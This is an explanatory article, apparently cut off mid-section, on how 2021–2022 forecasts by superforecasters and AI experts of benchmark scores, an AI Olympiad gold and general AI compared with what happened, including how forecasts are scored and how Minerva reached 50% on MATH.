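# How the 2021 and 2022 forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

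## Who made the forecasts, what they forecast and how forecasts are scored

In 2021 and 2022 two projects collected numerical forecasts of near-term progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters estimated how AI systems would score on well-known tests, how much they would cost to train, and in which year one would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Some of the forecasters were "superforecasters", generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and others were specialists in AI. Many of the forecasts can now be checked, and both groups mostly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that ran the larger project, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that across four tests the superforecasters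 had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, against 24.6% for the specialists.

The same people also estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of the specialists', which makes their record of forecasting ordinary test scores more important.

### The two groups

The term superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in a US intelligence community forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, most of which were settled within about a year, and the project called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that people who reached the top 2% typically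 stayed there, so luck explains only part of their success. The best forecasters were also more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts. The project's results offer little evidence on whether the skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to questions that take decades to settle.

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a subject. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the larger of the two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.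 The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two numbers, but the expert counts by field in the full report add up to 80.

The institute decides who counts as a "domain expert" separately for each question. On AI questions, only the AI specialists are domain experts, and a nuclear specialist counts as an outside expert. The domain-expert median on an AI question therefore comes from a few dozen people at most.

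The institute cautions that its experts are not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk. This probably matters less for forecasts of test scores than for forecasts of extinction, because a prior interest in that danger was part of what brought people to the tournament.

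### The two contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the earlier set of forecasts in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the forecasters predicted the best score of any AI system on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare systems, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, and Steinhardt's research group had helped to build both. He calls the Hypermind participants superforecasters too, though Hypermind recruited them through its own platform and not from the Good Judgment Project's top 2%. Progress in the first year far exceeded their predictions.

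The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and was much broader, with 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some came due within two or three years and others as late as 2100. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The hope was that debate would bring people with opposed views closer together, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

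### The four tests

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics contests, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Many come from the American contests AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an easy example, which asks for the value of "n choose n" for any positive integer n. This is the number of ways to pick all n objects from a set of n, so the answer is 1. The system has to produce an answer without a list to choose from, and the grader checks only whether the final expression matches the correct one. Guessing therefore rarely works, but a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns full credit.

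MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a knowledge test that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. In one physics question, a ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s², and the task is to find its acceleration just after someone throws it downward instead, with no air resistance. The answer is still 9.8 m/s², but a larger number is a tempting wrong option. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 50% on MMLU is a much weaker result than 50% on MATH. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. Language models learn from text on the internet, which Hendrycks and colleagues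 saw as an advantage because the test could then measure how much useful knowledge a model extracts from that text. However, a model may also have had some of the questions in its training text.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) requires a system to read a long text, often a short story, and answer multiple-choice questions about it. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), much more than typical models of the time could process at once. One question is "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" The correct answer is that he expected a reward, and the other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. People given very little time could answer only half of the questions, which Pang and colleagues took as a sign that skimming is not enough. Their baseline models scored 55.4%,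 and humans scored 93.5%.

It is less clear how much understanding a high QuALITY score requires. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for long texts, reports that some of the 202 QuALITY questions checked for it contained annotation errors and had to be corrected or deleted. It also reports that a system could solve most QuALITY questions by extracting the right paragraphs, without understanding the story as a whole.

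For the Olympiad, unlike these three, the forecasters predicted a date instead of a score, so underestimating progress meant naming a year that was too late. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, and about one contestant in twelve earns a gold medal. The first problem of the first Olympiad, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is (42n + 9) − (42n + 8) = 1, so any whole number that divides both must divide 1, and the fraction is in lowest terms. Recent problems are far harder. The organisers write new ones every year, which makes it unlikely that a system has seen the solutions.

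### How a forecast becomes a score

A single number such as "60% on MATH by 2024" does not show how sure the forecaster is, so the XPT asked each participant for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of what they expected. The 95th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the result has a 5% chance of exceeding.

Suppose a forecaster gives 40, 52, 60, 70 and 90 as the five percentiles for a test score, and the true score is 80. That is halfway between 70, the 75th percentile, and 90, the 95th. If the forecaster's probability is spread evenly between those two points, 80 is the 85th percentile, and the forecaster gave a 15% chance to a score of 80 or more. We use the chance of 80 or more because the chance of any exact score is tiny. If the true score were 93, the forecaster would have given less than a 5% chance to a score that high. We couldn't tell how much less, because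 the five percentiles don't show how the probability is spread above 90.

A single result above a forecaster's 95th percentile is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because a good forecaster should see one about one time in twenty. Repeated misses on the same side are stronger evidence. Steinhardt observes that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. A forecaster can make this mistake even when the middle of the forecast is sensible.

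For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the Good Judgment Project used. Write *p* for the forecaster's probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In the invented example, the forecast for "Will the score reach 80?" was 15% and the answer was yes, so the Brier score is (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36.

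Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used this measure to compare language models with people on 464 questions from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, and found that the best models still fell well short of expert forecasters.

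Brier scores are informative only over many questions, ideally unrelated ones. The AI tests are related, because a general improvement in language models tends to improve results on all of them. Four missed forecasts on these tests are therefore weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute combines forecasts by taking the median, the middle value when all the answers are sorted. The choice matters most for small probabilities. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is about 4.3%. A median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it ignores how extreme that answer is. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, although one of them had entered 21.9% in the first stage. On the questions that have come due, the institute found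 that medians improved on individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

### The estimates that nobody can score yet

Extinction forecasts can't be scored this way, because no one would be left to check the answer. For its long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for how well they predict one another's forecasts. It could measure that in 2022. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also do well on short-range forecasts, but no one knows whether they are also more accurate over 80 years.

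The median superforecaster in the XPT put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% and 20%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

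The 0.38% and 3% forecasts can't be checked until 2100. The usual argument for the lower number is that superforecasters have been accurate in the past, but mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute itself notes that nobody has evaluated them over such a long span. Their forecasts of test scores, training costs and the Olympiad date can be used to check their accuracy on AI, though only over a few years.

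## 2021 and 2022: the first contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind closed to new entries at the end of September 2021. Besides MATH and MMLU, it covered two computer vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing with objects in short videos. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the contest used "robust accuracy", which is the share of photographs that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to fool it. Steinhardt regards this as a safety property, whereas the other three benchmarks measure capability.

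*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules for MATH and MMLU. A score counted if the system's developers had reported it by the deadline in a paper or official announcement, even if nobody outside the company could use the system. On MATH, a system could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it on anything except the test questions.

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for its four yearly questions, with more money for the later years. Between 60 and 70 people shared each pool, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question.

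### The forecasts and the June 2022 results

When the contest opened, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at how high these were. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and he thought most people would score below 50% on it. He wasn't sure that the top of his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. The crowd's trend implied a score of about 80% by 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but wanted to know how they had arrived at their numbers.

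On 30 June 2022 Google announced a score of 50.3%.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the four intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would have been about 5%. The true chance is somewhat higher, because MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together. Even so, the MATH result was so far from the forecast that a slightly wider interval wouldn't have contained it.

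Robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmarks on which the crowd overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The result is weak evidence for that, because it was less than four points below the forecast and inside the 90% interval, and a single image benchmark can't represent safety in general.

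Steinhardt also believes that the typical machine-learning researcher would have forecast even less progress than the crowd did. Nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance, so his evidence is indirect. He considered himself more optimistic about the pace of progress than most of his colleagues, yet he had thought the crowd's MATH forecast was too high. At least one person had told his group that the MATH dataset was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do. The better forecasts of the AI specialists in the XPT are evidence against his view, but those specialists were not typical researchers.

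### How Google's model reached 50%

Google's model was Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had already trained in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

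The Minerva team then trained the model further on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text from web pages containing mathematics and arXiv preprints. Earlier web-scraping tools had often discarded formulas, but the team's tools kept the notation, so the model learned from complete expressions such as e^(πi) + 1 = 0.

The team tested Minerva by giving it four solved problems followed by the new one. A language model continues text in the style of what came before, so Minerva wrote out a solution step by step and then gave its answer. Writing out the steps helps because the model produces one token at a time and can use every earlier token when it chooses the next, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

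The last stage was majority voting. The team had the model solve each problem many times, with some randomness so that the solutions differed, and took the most common final answer. If the model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail. But out of 64 attempts, about 19 will give the right answer and at most about 6 will give the same wrong answer, so the vote will almost certainly succeed. Voting fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

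The team reported MATH scores for each model size:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on the mathematical text raised the largest model's score by about 25 points, and voting added another 17. Size mattered much less without those two steps. PaLM gained only about 7 points when its parameter count grew more than 60-fold. The largest PaLM scored 8.8%, still below the crowd's forecast of 12.7%, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted only the growth in model size would have expected too little progress.

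Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They searched the mathematical web pages used for training for the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers had received the most votes, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and its accuracy did not clearly drop. These checks were small, and the search did not cover PaLM's original training text.

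MATH gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, so the team also read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems. They estimated that about 8% of its correct answers used incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and 30% did at the hardest level. Correcting for an 8% error rate would lower Minerva's score by only about four points.

### Why the forecasters expected so much less

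The crowd forecast fast growth on MATH, with the score multiplying by between 1.5 and 1.8 each year rather than rising in a straight line. The score actually multiplied by about seven in the first year.

One reason is that a score of 6.9% on a new test is weak evidence of how hard the test will be for the next system. GPT-2, a model from 2019, got that score, and few teams had tried MATH. A system that often makes arithmetic mistakes will fail almost every problem with several steps, even when it has learned the method. Once it calculates more reliably, it becomes able to solve many of those problems at about the same time. The trend in early scores therefore can't show how close a system is to a large jump.

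Minerva's team also used new methods, taking its prompting style and majority voting from papers that other researchers published in 2022, after the contest had closed to entries. A forecaster in September 2021 could not have known about these papers, but could have allowed for someone finding an improvement of this kind.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland makes a similar criticism of his own forecasts. He had led the rankings on the forecasting site INFER, but he came 70th of 146 in Steinhardt's contest for 2022 after missing badly on MATH and MMLU, where he had expected slower progress than the crowd. He thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He also gave too little weight to how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. Models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE,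 a set of language-understanding tasks, about a year and a half after its release. On LAMBADA, which requires a system to predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores on MATH rose in almost the same way. Lifland then moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

Progress on such benchmarks is also uneven, because it depends on a few large projects. Steinhardt counted six papers between the start of 2019 and mid-2022 in which a language model set a broad new record, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. The accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date therefore depends partly on when companies publish.

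Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best result published before theirs, so if Google had waited one more day, the 2022 question would presumably have resolved at about that level, and the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high. But the crowd's forecast for June 2023 was 21%, which Minerva would have beaten by nearly 30 points. The delay would have changed which yearly forecast Minerva beat first, but MATH scores would still have reached the level expected for 2025 about three years early. Scores kept rising after that. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 1 January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

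The MMLU forecast failed without any such coincidence. In December 2021 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that its model Gopher scored 60.0%. This was already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022, only about ten weeks after the contest closed. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and better training. General improvements in language models were enough to reach these scores without any special technique for MMLU.

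### Did the interface make the forecasts too narrow?

Participants entered their forecasts on Hypermind as probability distributions, and on some questions the site limited how wide a distribution could be. When Lifland entered his forecasts in 2021, he called the limits arbitrary and said they made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. The interface also could not combine several distributions, so a forecaster who thought MATH scores would probably stay near 10%, but had a small chance of jumping to 50%, had no good way to express that.

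How much the misses reflect the forecasters' judgement rather than the website's limits depends on the benchmark.

The objection is serious for MMLU. Lifland thought there was about a 40% chance that, without the limits, his 90% interval would have included the result. He suspected the same might be true of the crowd.

The objection is much weaker for MATH. Lifland had not used the full width the site allowed for that question. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined distributions, but he was about 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. His median would have been too low in any case, and a limit on width mainly affects the tails of a forecast.

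Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for about $2,500. They forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using a different tool that placed no limits on the shape of a distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. A 2022 forecast from them would presumably have been lower. The low prizes on Hypermind can't explain this miss either, because Steinhardt paid Samotsvety well. But Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecasts and the group's may have shared some assumptions.

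Steinhardt later wrote that the Hypermind participants had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or perhaps had not tried hard enough. He cited Samotsvety's surprise as a reason to think better forecasters would also have missed the MATH result.

### A tournament that found no overall bias

Four questions from one contest are a small sample, and a larger tournament from the same period seems at first to contradict their results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a US foundation that funds work on risks from AI, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. It also recommended a contract of $121,124 for Hypermind to collaborate on the project. The tournament's questions covered computing hardware, benchmark scores, research output and economic impact.

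Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the Metaculus forecasts for the 69 of 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. For each question he found the percentile of the forecast at which the true result fell, reversing the scale for measures where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts have no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from bottom to top. The 69 results together passed a statistical test for an even spread.

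When Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They had slightly overestimated the economic measures, by an amount that chance could explain. Prieto published the percentile for every question, and averaging these by subject shows how the underestimates and overestimates cancel. An unbiased set of forecasts would average close to 50.

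| Subject | Questions | Average percentile of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 24 |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 23 |
| All questions | 69 | 44 |

The forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated most other things, so their lack of overall bias does not mean that they were accurate about AI progress. Only the test-score questions resemble Steinhardt's.

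Many of the overestimates also had little to do with the abilities of AI systems. The largest error was about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy in January 2022. Forecasters expected about 69 on the tournament's index, and the result was about 23, because shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up the price of graphics chips. Forecasters also expected researchers to post about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in 2021, and researchers posted about 8,100. The forecasters seem to have assumed that the number of papers would keep growing exponentially. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are good indicators of AI progress. The tournament's supercomputer questions, for example, were about machines that mostly run numerical simulations.

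Unlike the MATH question, most of the benchmark questions in this tournament were about established tests where the best systems were already improving slowly, and the misses were usually small. For June 2021, forecasters expected a score of 57.4 on COCO, which tests how well systems find objects in images, and the result was 58.7. This still fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast distribution because the middle half covered only 0.3 points. Forecasters had expected almost no change from the record at the time. Metaculus let them combine several distributions, so Hypermind's restrictions can't explain why these forecasts were so narrow. Forecasters seem to stay too close to the current record even when the software doesn't restrict them.

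Some benchmark forecasts were too high. Forecasters expected the best exact-match score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, to rise from 90.94 in June 2021 to 91.85 by February 2023, but it did not change. They also expected the record on WikiSQL, which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries, to rise by almost four points, and it did not change either. One explanation is that researchers had moved on to harder tests. If so, whether a forecast is too high or too low depends partly on the age of the benchmark. MATH was new in 2021 and had a very low record score, so there was far more room for results to exceed forecasts.

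Prieto reports that no one else had thoroughly checked his results. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked him how likely the bias on benchmarks was to be real rather than a statistical accident. Prieto answered that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He did not assume that the bias would continue, because forecasters might learn from it.

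Mühlbacher objected more strongly to the comparisons of accuracy. The tournament's average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on Metaculus. The score is in powers of two, so 0.70 corresponds to giving the true result about 1.6 times the probability that a flat distribution would have given it, and 2.17 to about 4.5 times. Mühlbacher pointed out that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual on the site and makes forecasting harder. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. The caveat weakens the claim that people forecast AI worse than other subjects, but it does not affect the direction of the errors on benchmarks.

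In July 2022 Lifland warned against drawing strong conclusions from the MATH and MMLU misses, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions had found weak signs that forecasters expected too much AI progress. But that analysis combined different kinds of question. In a later and larger set of Metaculus results, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmark scores, as those in Steinhardt's contest had, though by much less.

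## June to October 2022: what the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted about AI

The XPT opened in June 2022 and closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 June, while many participants were still working on their first forecasts, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3% on MATH. The organisers asked participants to forecast the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2024 and 2030, the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and when much more general AI systems would arrive.

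### The test-score forecasts before and after Minerva

The median participant made their first forecast around July and their final one around October. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. That was less than five points above the score Google had just published.

Steinhardt takes this as a sign that the superforecasters had poor intuitions about AI. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. He acknowledges that the experts may have heard about Minerva before they made those forecasts, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time in the first round.

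Those allowances weaken his conclusion. A forecaster who hadn't heard of Minerva would have started from a record of 6.9%, so 55% would have meant an eightfold rise in two years. A year earlier, the Hypermind crowd had started from the same record, and its central forecast for June 2024 was 31%. The first-round number probably shows that many superforecasters weren't following the news about language models, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly from what they knew.

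By the final round, the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters had changed their forecast much more, and Steinhardt's August 2023 comparison with Metaculus gives a rough idea of their final numbers. The Metaculus median was then 88.9%, and the crowd gave a 25% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance to a score above the experts' 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was therefore between 88.9% and 95%, at least 34 points higher than in July. Steinhardt also notes that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was smaller for the experts. Their gap on MATH was 15 points, which implies that the superforecasters' median was below 80%.

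The Metaculus median for MMLU was 90.2%, and the crowd gave a 50% chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile was about 90%. The crowd gave only a 30% chance of a score above the experts' 95th percentile, so that percentile was somewhat higher.

These group percentiles don't show how much the members disagreed. In its analyses, the Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of the members' 95th percentiles. If five forecasters put their 95th percentiles at 60, 75, 85, 95 and 99, the group's would be 85. A result of 90 would then count as outside the group's range, even though it was below two of the forecasters' 95th percentiles.

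Some participants cited the Hypermind contest to argue for higher forecasts. One described how far off the crowd's MATH forecast had been and added, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" It is hard to tell how much such arguments influenced anyone, because by October every participant could also have read about Minerva.

At least one well-informed participant deliberately skipped the MMLU question. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, the participant said they had known the MMLU result of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. Another commenter wished the forecasts had included that information, but the participant replied that people who learn a result in confidence have a duty to their source not to use it. A public contest on AI is therefore likely to lose some of the people who know most about the next result.

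The two groups' forecasts for 2030 were closer together. *The extinction tournament* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the institute's finding that there was "little or no separation between the groups" on the 2030 questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. This may be because scores cannot exceed 100%. Experts who expected 80% on MATH in 2024 could add at most 20 points for 2030, while the superforecasters, who started lower, could add more.

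AI reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. The AI experts generally predicted somewhat earlier dates than other participants for such milestones.

### When would general AI arrive?

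*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects the forecasts of more general AI. The participants worked with four definitions, and their answers depended heavily on which one they were using.

To count as "advanced AI", a single system had to meet four criteria. It had to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a human and try to tell which is which. It also had to answer questions competently across many fields, do well on interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

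Forecasters also predicted whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This question has a clear way to resolve, but the answer depends on one man's judgement and willingness to speak.

The other two definitions come from a survey that the institute sent to participants between November 2022 and February 2023, so some of them probably answered after trying ChatGPT. Participants answered without team discussion and were not rewarded for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy or society to a comparable degree. It defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which the world economy's output in one year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

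| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts | Number who answered, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) | 32–34, 23–24, 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 27–32, 12–15, 5 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% | same |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% | same |
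| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% | 78, 59, 23 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% | 78, 58, 23 |

The superforecasters gave the later date or the lower probability in every row. Their date for advanced AI was also late compared with other forecasts of the time. When the XPT closed, Metaculus had a median of 2028 for an easier definition of AGI and 2040 for a harder one. Hadshar places the XPT's four criteria between the two in difficulty. The superforecasters' median was therefore at least 20 years later than the one Metaculus users would probably have given, and the AI experts' median was at least six years later. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. But it defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable human with access to experts, and Bostrom might require more than that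 before affirming that AGI exists.

The superforecasters seem to have considered advanced AI an easier milestone than Bostrom's AGI. They gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Their probability for Bostrom's AGI by that year is about 31%, if it rises linearly between 2050 and 2100.

Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The survey also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year at any time before 2100. That is the same event as "transformative AI", with 30 more years for it to happen, so its probability can't be lower. Yet the superforecasters' median was 3.75% for 2070 but 3% for 2100, and the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 but 5% for 2100. The medians could be lower for 2100 only if some respondents gave the longer period a lower probability. They may have reacted to the phrase "transformative AI" in one question and to the bare growth figure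 in the other.

Hadshar found a similar problem with AGI. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The survey's 13% and 25% for AGI by 2070 are therefore only rough indications of opinion, since a different wording could have changed them a lot.

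### How much can a median of five answers bear?

Only five AI experts forecast whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so their median of 9% for 2030 is one person's answer. Nine gave a date for advanced AI.

If the five were a random sample from a large population of AI specialists, each would have an even chance of being above or below the population's median. The range of their answers would miss that median only if all five fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. We would therefore need the whole range, from the lowest answer to the highest, to be about 94% sure of including the median. With nine answers, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest gives about 96% confidence, as does the range from the seventh to the seventeenth of the survey's 23. The real uncertainty is larger, because the XPT's experts were volunteers and not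 a random sample.

The median of such a small group can be unstable, as the question about economic growth shows. In the tournament, the median forecast of five AI experts was a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In the survey, the median of 23 AI experts was 5%. The superforecasters' median changed little, from 2.75% among 34 people in the tournament to 3% among 78 in the survey.

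Small samples also make it hard to interpret how opinions moved during the tournament. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates, a measure of their spread, fell by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among the AI experts, it rose by 35% and 207%. The superforecasters' views converged, while the experts' seem to have diverged. But a single person could have caused most of the experts' change on the Bostrom question. For example, if five experts say 5%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 15%, and the last changes to 35%, the standard deviation roughly triples while the median stays at 9%.

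The gap between the groups is better supported than the experts' exact probabilities. The full group of experts, with 12 to 15 people on the Bostrom question and 58 or 59 in the survey, also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. But many of these experts worked on nuclear weapons, biology or risk in general, so they cannot replace a larger sample of AI specialists. Their higher estimates may also reflect the interest in existential risk that brought some of them to the tournament.

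### The reasons the teams wrote down

The organisers asked each team to summarise its members' arguments. The summaries are mostly about advanced AI and Bostrom's AGI, but many of the same arguments apply to test scores.

Forecasters who argued for early dates pointed to recent results. One team thought an AI might pass the Turing test within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and as rumours suggested they would with GPT-4. Some forecasters cited the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models, more data and more computing power are enough to reach AGI without new theoretical breakthroughs. One team took Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform many kinds of task, as a sign that a single system could meet several of the criteria for advanced AI.

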